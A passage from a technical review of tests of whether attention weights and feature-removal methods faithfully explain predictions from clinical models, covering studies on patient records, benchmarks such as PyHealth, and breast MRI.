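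Wiegreffe and Pinter also used an adversary's weights to guide the simple model, and the simple model's F1 on diabetes dropped to 0.503. They took this as a sign that the adversary's weights were poorer explanations. The comparison is a little unfair for diabetes, because they used the adversary whose own F1 was only 0.690. It is more convincing for film reviews, where the adversary was as accurate as the original model (0.905 against 0.902). The simple model scored only 0.700 there with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original weights. On anaemia, the adversary's weights worked as well as the original's.

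### What the two sides meant by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace found that different attention weights can give nearly the same predictions, and so did Wiegreffe and Pinter, so their experiments conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to identify the inputs responsible for an output, and attention weights don't do that if they could highlight other inputs without affecting the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide one explanation among several. They add that if an explanation only has to be plausible, alternative explanations are no objection, and the right test is to ask people whether they find it plausible.

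The stricter meaning seems the natural one on a ward, where a doctor who sees furosemide shaded dark red will probably assume that the estimate would have been different without it. None of the four tests in the reply checks that assumption. The guide test comes closest, but it shows only that the weights contain information useful for predicting the diagnosis, not that the original model relied on the highlighted words.

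Moving attention weight away from a word does not remove the word's information, because the recurrent network has already spread it to other positions. A prediction that stays the same under new weights may therefore still depend on the word. Tests that shuffle the weights or search for alternative ones are evidence against treating the weights as the only explanation of a prediction. They cannot show that a highlighted entry was unimportant, which requires changing the record itself.

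In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute and take the middle position that attention gives a partial signal, which researchers have to confirm by intervening in the model.

### The same tests on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, moved from billing codes to tasks closer to what hospitals want. They used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care, death within a year, and 25 common conditions of intensive care patients (phenotyping). They also used Massachusetts General Hospital records of 7,174 people who had hip or knee replacements to predict readmission for complications, separately for each joint. The notes averaged between about 2,600 and 3,900 words per patient.

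They compared attention with gradients in a recurrent network and in the simplest model, which processes each word separately. Where the table gives a range, the two numbers are the averages for patients with and without the outcome, with the lower average first.

| Task | Kendall's tau, recurrent | Kendall's tau, simplest |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 |
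| Knee complications | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 |
| Hip complications | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 |
| Phenotyping | 0.24 | 0.89 |

All the correlations were statistically significant, but with thousands of words per patient, even a weak correlation would be. A tau of 0.24 means the two rankings put 62% of word pairs in the same order (ignoring ties), compared with 50% expected by chance.

Jain and colleagues then repeated the shuffling and the search. In most cases the predictions stayed the same for the recurrent network, a convolutional one and the simplest model. In one MIMIC-III record, the search changed the weights substantially, but the output only moved from 0.694 to 0.699. The simplest model's weights agreed well with gradients, yet they could still be replaced without changing most predictions. Evidently, weights can agree with another importance measure without being the only ones that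 produce a given prediction.

Most patients in these datasets did not have the outcome. In the knee surgery test set, for example, only 48 of the 630 people had complications. In the diabetes task, negative predictions could stay the same under almost any attention weights. A result that holds for most patients is therefore weak evidence about the high-risk ones, whose predictions a doctor is most likely to want explained.

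In a new test, Jain and colleagues also set the recurrent network's attention weights using logistic regression on word counts. The regression gives each word a coefficient, its log odds, which measures how strongly the word raises or lowers the predicted risk. They took the absolute values of these coefficients and put them through a softmax to get the attention weights. In one version they swapped these weights in after training, and in another they used them from the start. The table shows the AUROC of each version.

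| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Learned attention | Log odds swapped in after training | Log odds from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Phenotyping | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

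Attention raised the AUROC substantially, by 0.08 to 0.13. But the network did about as well with attention weights from a different model, even though those weights could differ considerably from its own. The largest loss from the swap was 0.05, in phenotyping. The surgical test sets contained so few complications that the small differences there may be due to chance.

The log odds are a sensible guide to which words matter, so the swap replaced one informed set of weights with another. It does not show that any weights would work as well. Comparing against equal weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did in their reply, would have separated the benefit of choosing the right words from the benefit of adding up all the positions. Still, Jain and colleagues have good grounds to conclude that treating attention weights as explanations of predictions from clinical notes is unwarranted. Their logistic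 regression, whose coefficients anyone can read, was about as accurate as the best network on every task.

### Weights that carry the answer

Attention weights can also affect the prediction in the wrong way, because a model can use the pattern of weights itself as a signal. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. In the paper's extreme example, the attention layer processes the whole text, then puts the weight on the first word if the answer is positive and on the last word if it is negative. The later layers can then get the answer from the position of the weight alone.

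One experiment tested whether models encode their predictions in the attention weights by adding four meaningless tokens, A, B, C and D, to every film review in a dataset. The attention layer used the full review to calculate the weights but could assign them only to the first five words and the four tokens. If attention picked out informative content, the tokens should have received almost no weight. Instead, a model that simply added up the weighted vectors used the choice of token to encode whether a review was positive or negative. The tokens received 68% of the weight for positive reviews, nearly all of it on A, and 93% for negative reviews, spread over B, C and D.

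A model could do something similar with medical records, since every patient has an entry for sex and one for date of birth. After computing the risk from the rest of the record, it could learn to put its weight on sex for high-risk patients and on date of birth for low-risk ones. The screen would then highlight "female" as the reason for a woman's high estimate. Moving the weight to her date of birth would change the prediction sharply, so the model would pass a shuffling test even though its highlights were useless as explanations.

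Bai and colleagues encouraged the shortcut by designing their experiment so that attention could not reach most of the review. Their result shows that shortcuts can arise, but not that they are common in models of patient records. It still weakens the guide test in Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. The recurrent network had processed the whole summary before it set the attention weights, so the weights may have helped the simple model partly by encoding the network's own prediction.

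Two remedies reduced the problem. In the first, the researchers trained the later layers with random attention weights and froze them before training the attention layer, so the layers could not jointly learn to encode the label in the attention weights. In the second, they gave each training example an importance of P(y)/P(y|m), where y is the label and m the pattern of attention weights, to reduce the influence of examples whose weights reveal the label. In the model that adds up the vectors, the tokens' share for negative reviews fell from 93% to 21% with the first remedy and 7% with the second.

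### Switching off whole heads

A transformer has many sets of attention weights, so changing one of them may do little. Researchers therefore often switch off an entire head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, normally 1, and set ξ to 0 for the head they wanted to test. Kadem and Zheng describe a gentler variant that replaces the output with its average over the dataset, because the later layers may never have received an output of zero during training.

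Michel and colleagues switched off the 96 heads that process the source sentence in a translation model, one at a time. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality in only eight cases, and in four of those the quality improved. When the researchers removed many heads at once, starting with the least important, the translation model performed about as well without roughly 20% of its heads, and the language model BERT without roughly 40%. Performance fell sharply when they removed more. Heads can compensate for each other, so testing them one at a time understates how much the model depends on them as a group.

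*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes the same difficulty in chest X-rays. Hospitals often print text in the corner of an image, and a model that relies on this text may fail at another hospital. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined a general-purpose image model with 144 attention heads and found one head that attended mainly to the corner in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they painted over the text, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in the affected images and did not change in the others.

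They then switched off the corresponding head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The predicted diagnosis changed in 5% of images, about equally often whether or not the head had attended to the corner. Switching off two more suspicious heads raised this to 10%, again with no special effect on the images with attention to the corner.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information, so the model still uses the text. The translation results make this plausible. But painting over the text showed only that the text attracts the head's attention, not that the diagnosis depends on it. Perhaps the later layers make little use of this head's output, in which case a heat map of its attention would alarm a radiologist about a shortcut the model does not use. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the text would help to decide between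 these explanations.

### A test from October 2026

Developers of new medical models have begun to include weight tests in their papers. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) presents a model that forecasts a patient's next measurements. For each variable, such as heart rate or lactate, the model stores the latest value, the time since it was measured and the recent rate of change, then uses attention to combine information across variables. The paper evaluates the model's accuracy on five datasets, four from intensive care and one of American climate records, but reports the weight test only for PhysioNet, an intensive care dataset with 37 variables.

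The ablation test, following Serrano and Smith, set the three largest attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and measured the change in each forecast's squared error. It did the same with the three smallest weights. A paired bootstrap gave the confidence interval. It took the difference in each forecast's error with and without the change, drew many random samples from these differences, and measured how much the average varied.

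| Weights set to zero | Change in mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest | +0.0417 | 0.0415 to 0.0420 |
| Three smallest | −0.0000112 | −0.0000119 to −0.0000105 |

The model's normal error on this dataset is about 0.0023, so removing the largest weights made it nearly twenty times as high. The effect varied widely between variables. The error for oxygen saturation rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, while the error for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, rose only from 0.064 to 0.076.

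Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. The model's design partly supports this, because each vector that attention weighs contains information from only one variable, and earlier studies found attention most reliable in models of that kind. But comparing the three largest weights with the three smallest is an easy test to pass. The three smallest may already be close to zero, in which case setting them to zero changes almost nothing, whatever the variables are. The three largest can be a big part of the total, and in one lactate forecast in the paper they made up half. A comparison with three randomly chosen variables would have been more informative, and one with the three highest-gradient variables would have been harder to pass. Serrano and Smith exposed the weaknesses of attention by comparing it with gradients. The narrow intervals show that the average change was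 estimated precisely, but they don't make up for the missing comparisons.

The attention weights also affect only part of each forecast, because CVTA starts from the variable's latest value and uses attention to calculate an adjustment. In the lactate example, the last measurement was 16.96 and the forecast was 21.33, so attention accounts for the predicted rise of 4.37 but not for the already dangerously high level.

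The formulas for the weights use the time since each variable's last measurement and whether staff have measured it at all, but not the result. This also limits how well the weights can explain a prediction, because two patients with the same variables measured at the same times would get identical weights, even if one had a lactate of 2 and the other a lactate of 17.

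## Does removing the highlighted features change the prediction?

Feature ablation tests whether a prediction depended on a highlighted entry by changing the patient's record instead of the attention weights. It works for any explanation that ranks features, so researchers can use it to compare attention directly with other methods.

### The procedure

A full test has six steps:

1. Run the model on the complete record and note the predicted probability.
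2. Rank the features by the scores that the explanation gives them.
3. Remove the k highest-ranked features and run the model again.
4. Put them back, remove low-ranked features instead, and run the model again.
5. Put those back and remove k features chosen at random. Repeat this with several draws and average the results.
6. Do the same for many patients and average the changes.

Most models need a value in every position, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing it with a value such as zero or an average. The choice of replacement can affect the result.

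The two most common scores come from work on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, and proposed two ways to test whether a model relied on the passages it selected. The first is comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = p(full record) − p(record without the top k features)

The second is sufficiency, which *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines for ranked features as:

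sufficiency = p(full record) − p(top k features only)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top-ranked features changes the prediction substantially, and low sufficiency, because those features alone produce nearly the same prediction. DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

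In both formulas, p is the probability of whichever outcome the model predicted from the full record. If a woman's estimated risk of readmission is 5%, the model predicts that she will stay out of hospital, and p is 0.95. Her comprehensiveness score then measures how much the highlighted entries supported that prediction. Since patients without the outcome are usually the majority, an average over all patients mainly measures support for predictions of "no".

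### One patient

Suppose a model estimates that a man in intensive care has a 0.80 risk of dying, and the explanation highlights his lactate, blood pressure and ventilator setting.

| Version of the record | Estimated risk | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | |
| Without the three highlighted entries | 0.35 | 0.45 (comprehensiveness) |
| With only the three highlighted entries | 0.70 | 0.10 (sufficiency) |
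| Without three random entries | 0.72 | 0.08 (random baseline) |

The prediction depended on the highlighted entries. Removing them lowered the predicted risk by 0.45, while removing three random entries lowered it by 0.08. The random removal may have had an effect because one of the three entries was informative, or because any gap in the record changes the model's output. Without that comparison, a reader might attribute the whole 0.45 drop to the explanation's choice of entries.

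A sufficiency test also needs a random baseline. If the model estimates a risk of 0.30 from three random entries, then 0.70 from the highlighted ones is impressive. If it estimates 0.68 from almost any three entries, because nearly everyone in the training data was very ill, the highlights have added little.

The 0.45 is the combined effect of the three entries, and the test does not show how much each contributes. If one highlighted entry raises the predicted risk and another lowers it, their effects can cancel within one patient, just as effects can cancel in an average over many patients. Some researchers therefore also remove entries separately, or rank only those that push the estimate in the predicted direction.

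### When the scores disagree

One explanation of a prediction can score better than another on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this disagreement as a practical problem for anyone choosing or auditing an explanation method.

To see how a reversal can happen, suppose a model starts from a risk of 0.10. It adds 0.15 if the patient is over 80 and 0.40 if the record contains both a diuretic and a poor kidney test, but nothing for either of those alone. A patient with all three has a predicted risk of 0.65.

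| Highlighted entry | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diuretic | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The diuretic scores better than age on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. Both scores are correct, because the diuretic matters a great deal but only in combination with the kidney test. A paper that reported only one score would miss either the diuretic's importance or its dependence on the kidney test.

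Medical papers also use the names Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Fidelity+ is the change after removing the k most important features, so it is close to comprehensiveness. Fidelity− is the change after removing unimportant features, but authors differ on how many to remove. If a record has 200 features and k is 3, the sufficiency formula removes 197, while one version of Fidelity− removes only the three lowest-ranked. That version is much easier to pass, since almost any method can find three features that a model ignores.

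### Deletion and insertion curves

The choice of k is arbitrary, so many researchers remove the features one after another and plot the prediction at each step. *RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, proposed two such curves. A deletion curve starts with the full image and removes pixels, most important first. An insertion curve starts with an uninformative image and adds the pixels back in the same order. If the ranking is good, the deletion curve drops early and has a small area under it, while the insertion curve rises early and has a large area under it.

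*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, and interprets this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier no longer recognises the bird. This is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0. A steady decline that reached 0 after 54% of the pixels were removed would give the same area.

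The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises the same information by averaging the falls in predicted risk. If removing one, two and three entries lowers the intensive care patient's predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.62, 0.46 and 0.35, the falls are 0.18, 0.34 and 0.45, and their average is 0.32.

Methods can also rank differently on the two curves. *TimeREISE* (2022) applied both tests to time series, starting the insertion test from a series of average values. In one comparison, the order of the methods reversed between deletion and insertion. Gradient-based rankings, which tend to pick out isolated spikes, did better on insertion.

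### What the random baseline adds

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a random baseline in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*. Their system, Cedar, uses a language model to predict the course of diabetes in children and lists the record values behind each prediction. These lists come from the language model's own text rather than from attention weights, but the removal test is the same.

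Masking the ten values that Cedar ranked highest changed the predicted probability by 0.32 on average. Masking ten random values from the same patients changed it by 0.065, averaged over 20 draws for each patient. Masking the highest-ranked values therefore had about five times the effect.

Palacios and colleagues calculate sufficiency as 1 minus the change in probability, so their score of 0.95 means that the listed values alone nearly reproduced the prediction. Under the definition above, 0.95 would be a very poor result, which is why readers have to check the formulas. Their comprehensiveness is the share of single values whose removal changes the probability by at least 0.10. It was only 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1, because the predictions depended on many values together.

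The random features must also be ones that could have affected the prediction. An intensive care record laid out as a grid of hours and variables is mostly empty, and deleting an empty cell changes nothing. A random baseline that included many empty cells would therefore be very easy to beat. Palacios and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing only from the values available for each patient.

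### Attention in a stroke model

Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, applied the removal test to plain attention scores. They used the first 24 hours of intensive care data from MIMIC-III to predict whether patients with a haemorrhagic stroke (a bleed in the brain) would die between the second and seventh day. Only 14% of the 2,089 stays ended in death, so the researchers left out most of the survivors to get a balanced set of 614 stays. Each record had seven vital signs measured hourly and 196 other features.

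The attention model had an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.822 for logistic regression and 0.817 for a recurrent network. Fidelity+ measures the change in accuracy when the k most important features are replaced with random values. With features ranked by attention, the AUROC fell by 0.3617 to about 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

Feng and colleagues conclude that attention explains its model better than the rival methods explain theirs. The table gives the evidence.

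| Model | How features were ranked | AUROC, top features replaced | Probability, top features replaced | AUROC, bottom features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Size of coefficient | −0.07 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.09 |
| Recurrent network | SHAP | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.01 |
| Attention model | Attention | −0.36 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| Attention model | SHAP | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.01 |

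Comparing attention in one model with SHAP in another can't separate the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the model. Suppose the attention model relies on five features and the logistic regression spreads its reliance over fifty. Replacing the top five would greatly reduce the first model's performance and barely affect the second's, even if both rankings were perfect.

Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by also applying SHAP to the attention model. Replacing the features identified using SHAP lowered AUROC (0.40 against 0.36) and predicted probability (0.29 against 0.25) slightly more than replacing those identified using attention. Attention did slightly better on the area under the precision–recall curve (0.09 against 0.07) and at identifying unimportant features. On this evidence, the two methods performed about equally well. The paper gives no margins of error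 for these scores, and with 614 stays a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance.

In the logistic regression rows, ranking features by coefficient size did much worse on AUROC than ranking them by SHAP, although both describe the same simple model. A coefficient is the same for every patient. SHAP also takes account of the patient's own feature values, which coefficients and raw attention weights both leave out.

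The AUROC change of −0.3617 is hard to interpret for two reasons. Feng and colleagues do not report k, the number of features replaced, so the fall could come from replacing five features or a hundred. They also do not compare it with the fall from replacing randomly chosen features. Putting random numbers into a large part of any record would push the AUROC towards 0.5, however the features were chosen.

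### The PyHealth benchmark

In March 2026, Fan and colleagues published a broader comparison that included a random baseline, built on the open-source toolkit PyHealth. Its models used diagnosis codes and laboratory results from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

For each task they trained StageNet without the added attention layer, StageNet with it, and a transformer, giving nine combinations of model and task. The slowest explanation methods would have taken too long to run on every patient, so they tested about 1,000 randomly selected cases.

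They compared six methods and a baseline that highlighted features at random. Gradient-weighted attention, Integrated Gradients and SHAP appear above. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many altered copies of a record. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a record with its activity for a reference input and passes the differences back layer by layer. GIM, from Edin and colleagues, adjusts the gradients for the way a softmax shifts weight between similar items.

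The benchmark scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and counted how often one method outscored another. Gradient-weighted attention requires an attention layer, so the benchmark could include it in only six of the nine combinations.

| Method | Beat the random baseline | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | |
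| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, did worse than highlighting features at random in three of the nine combinations. A method no better than chance would beat the random baseline in at least six of nine comparisons about a quarter of the time, so the benchmark gives little reason to trust LIME or DeepLIFT on this kind of data.

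Gradient-weighted attention did best overall, beating every other method in at least four of six combinations. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is small, and if the two were equally good, it would still win at least four of six about a third of the time. Speed is a stronger argument for it. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 cases in the mortality task would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was fifteen times as fast as Integrated Gradients, which implies roughly three hours.

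Win counts also ignore the size of each win, and the combinations are not equally informative. On length of stay, the transformer was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58% or more for the other two models, and explaining a badly trained model is weak evidence about a good one. The ketoacidosis results are also limited, because the transformer's accuracy and F1 score imply that at most three or four patients in 1,000 had the condition. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include almost none of them, so the test would measure how well the methods explain a prediction of "no ketoacidosis".

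Multiplying the two scores also has a drawback. When comprehensiveness is close to zero, the product is close to zero regardless of sufficiency. Comprehensiveness can even be negative if the removed features had been lowering the predicted probability, and then better sufficiency makes the product worse. Fan and colleagues also plot the two scores separately, which helps, but they do not state how many features they removed or what they replaced them with.

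They conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful basis for explanations "when leveraged properly". That qualification is essential because the six methods did not include raw attention weights. The benchmark is evidence for multiplying attention by gradients, but not for the simpler practice of shading the entries with the largest weights.

### Raw attention against chance

Yeo, Kang and colleagues filled part of this gap in November 2026 with *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They tested models' own attention on 48-hour intensive care records from about 75,000 stays in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV combined. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than seven days. Four of the five models had attention weights that the researchers could use as an explanation.

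In the main test, each removed measurement was replaced with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable. The table shows the AOPC averaged over tasks and datasets; higher is better.

| Model | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

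Attention scored above chance in all four models, so the weights carry some information about which measurements matter. The amount varies widely: attention roughly matched Integrated Gradients in two models but had well under half its score in the other two. Pretraining a model without changing its architecture cut attention's score by almost two thirds. Which method scores higher also depends on what replaces the removed values.

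Attention did much worse on sufficiency. When the pretrained transformer predicted death from MIMIC-III records, keeping only the tenth of measurements with the highest attention lowered the predicted probability by 0.250, while keeping a random tenth lowered it by 0.051. Across the four models and two datasets, attention did worse than random selection in five of the eight mortality comparisons that kept a tenth of the measurements.

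Integrated Gradients did worse than random selection in six of the eight comparisons, so the problem is not limited to attention. A likely reason is that high-ranked measurements tend to be abnormal. Most patients survive, and the model usually predicts survival from many normal readings. A random tenth of the record is a fair sample of those readings, while the highest-ranked tenth makes a recovering patient look ill. The highlights may accurately show where the danger signs are without explaining why the model expects the patient to live.

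Yeo and colleagues also propose their own method, which groups measurements into recurring patterns. It had the highest AOPC in four of the five models. They trained part of it to choose patterns whose removal changes the prediction. AOPC measures nearly the same thing, so this training gave the method an advantage.

### Removing a whole type of data

Researchers can also remove an entire data type, such as every scan or every genetic result. This is a coarser test than removing a single blood pressure reading, but it is closer to a situation doctors often face, because many patients never have a brain scan.

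*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used this approach to test explanations of dementia predictions. A small transformer estimated whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. All 307 participants had basic details such as age, cognitive tests and four other types of data: structural MRI, amyloid PET (a scan for a protein linked to Alzheimer's), spinal fluid measurements and a genetic risk marker. Kamalov hid every possible combination of these four, explained the prediction made from the remaining data, and then restored each hidden type to see how the model would have used it.

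The explanations were Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, with each data type treated as one feature. Suppose the values for three types are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.05, and the last type is missing. The absolute values total 0.30, so the missing type gets 0.05 of 0.30, or 17% of the credit. Kamalov calls credit given to missing data phantom attribution.

Missing data types received 12% to 23% of the credit on average, depending on how the model handled them. When all four types were missing, their share rose to 28% to 45%. A doctor could therefore see a PET scan listed among the main reasons for a prediction about a patient who never had one.

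Part of this credit may be legitimate. Whether a patient has had a scan can be informative, and a model given that information may adjust its estimate accordingly. Kamalov's measure cannot separate this effect from credit given to an invented value. It also depends on the reference point for the Shapley values. Filling gaps with the average appeared to produce no phantom attribution when the reference was also the average, because the two cancelled out. When the reference was a sample of real participants, phantom attribution was 18%.

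Kamalov then had four language models turn the explanations into short reports for a memory clinic. This produced 51,200 reports, one for every combination of 40 participants, 16 patterns of missing data, five ways of handling the gaps, four sets of instructions and the four models. Some contained claims about whether a missing test would change the assessment. Kamalov still had the hidden data, and so could restore the test and check whether the estimated risk moved by at least 0.10.

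| Instructions to the language model | Claims correct, three open models | Claims correct, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 39% | 17% |
| Missing data types named | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with claims checked and revised | 69% | 99.9% |

The open models usually wrote that the missing test would change the assessment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually wrote that it would not. Both claims were unfounded, because the list of contributions does not show how the prediction model would respond to a result it has not received.

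Restoring the test moved the estimate by 0.10 or more for only 26% of the open models' claims. A report that always stated "this test would not change the assessment" would therefore have been right about 74% of the time, more often than the open models were, even with checking. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same constant answer would have been right 83% of the time, slightly above Sonnet's own score with the template. Only Sonnet's checked reports clearly beat the constant answer, and they did so because the checker had already run the prediction model with the test restored and sent back any claim that didn't match the result.

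Telling the open language models which data were missing did increase how often they mentioned that a data type was missing, from 48% to 88% of cases, and they almost stopped citing missing data as evidence.

Kamalov recommends that software either generate statements about further tests by running the prediction model or leave them out. If a real patient has not had a scan, there is no result to restore, so the software would have to try a range of possible results. It might then report that a positive scan would raise the estimate considerably and a negative one would hardly change it. This would describe only how the model responds to the scan, and whether the patient should have one is a medical question.

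## When do removal tests give the wrong answer?

A removal test uses the change in a prediction to estimate how much the model relied on the removed entries. But the change may come from whatever the tester put in their place. A prediction can also stay the same even though the model relied on the entries, because the record contains the same information elsewhere or because later layers make up for the loss.

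### Records unlike anything in the training data

A removal test can mislead when it creates an input unlike the model's training data, known as an out-of-distribution input. Suppose a tester removes a patient's heart rate by setting it to zero. Hardly any training record has a heart rate of zero, so the model's estimate may rise or fall sharply for reasons unrelated to how it used the real value.

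Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of every picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the pictures and the original classifier could not use it.

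The same problem can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy soon fell, even though only uninformative features had been removed. Models retrained at each step kept their accuracy until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

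*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes random masks that change a picture's classification while leaving most of its content intact. With such masks, tests often did poorly at distinguishing valid explanations from random ones. Comparing explanations with a random baseline reveals this problem but does not fix it.

The usual remedy is to replace the removed value with a more realistic one. The table shows the options for a patient whose lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, is 6.0 when a normal value is about 1. The numbers are invented.

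| Replacement | New value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Impossible in a patient, unless the software rescales values so that zero is the average |
| Average of the training data | 2.0 | May clash with the rest of the record |
| Normal value | 1.0 | Presents the patient as healthy |
| Patient's nearest other result | 5.6 | Changes so little that it may hide the model's reliance |
| Result from a random patient | 1.4 | Needs many draws, and may clash with the rest of the record |
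| No test at all | none | Looks like a decision not to order the test |

The choice of replacement value affects what a removal test measures. Replacing a lactate of 6.0 with 1.0 measures how much the estimate depends on the lactate being abnormal, while replacing it with 5.6 measures how much it depends on the exact result. Readers can't tell what a paper's test measured unless the paper names the replacement.

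### Four replacements in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues tested the effect of the replacement directly in their breast MRI study of September 2026. They used 1,022 samples, each showing one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained the transformer on 792 samples, validated it on 114 and tested it on 116.

The study compared seven methods. Last-layer attention, attention rollout and gradient-weighted rollout work as described earlier. Grad-SAM multiplies attention by gradients without rollout, and GMAR uses gradients to weight each attention head in a rollout. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM apply gradients to the model's internal image features instead of its attention weights.

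The researchers removed patches of the scan in steps of 5%, starting with the most important, and calculated the area under the deletion curve (lower is better). They removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced patches with black or white, using values outside the range found in any test image, and the third used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks a patch inside the transformer so that no other position can use information from it, which requires no artificial value.

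| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the best method scored 0.346 and random removal scored 0.355, and their 95% intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512, and the intervals were far apart. The model and the explanations were the same in both tests.

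The reason seems to be that random black patches ruined the prediction wherever they fell, which left a good explanation little room to do better. In the random row, they brought the score almost down to one third, the average over the three classes for a model that gives every image the same three probabilities.

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the two leading methods, whose scores never differ by more than 0.010 and whose intervals always overlap. The paper also gives GMAR's score under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another. There is much stronger evidence that a poor replacement can make good explanations look no better than random ones.

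A deletion test tracks the model's confidence in one diagnosis. This favours gradient-based maps, which are specific to that diagnosis (class-specific), over last-layer attention and plain rollout, which give the same map for every diagnosis (class-agnostic). The table shows the scores with attention masking before and after the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over the three diagnoses. They used absolute gradients to combine evidence for and against each diagnosis.

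| Method | Map for one diagnosis | Map averaged over diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Last-layer attention | | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | | 0.413 |

When averaging put the methods on equal terms by removing the maps' link to one diagnosis, gradient-weighted rollout did no better than last-layer attention. But Grad-CAM fell most of the way to the random score of 0.512, while Grad-SAM improved slightly. Averaging may therefore also damage some maps, so it is hard to say how much of the original advantage came from the link to one diagnosis.

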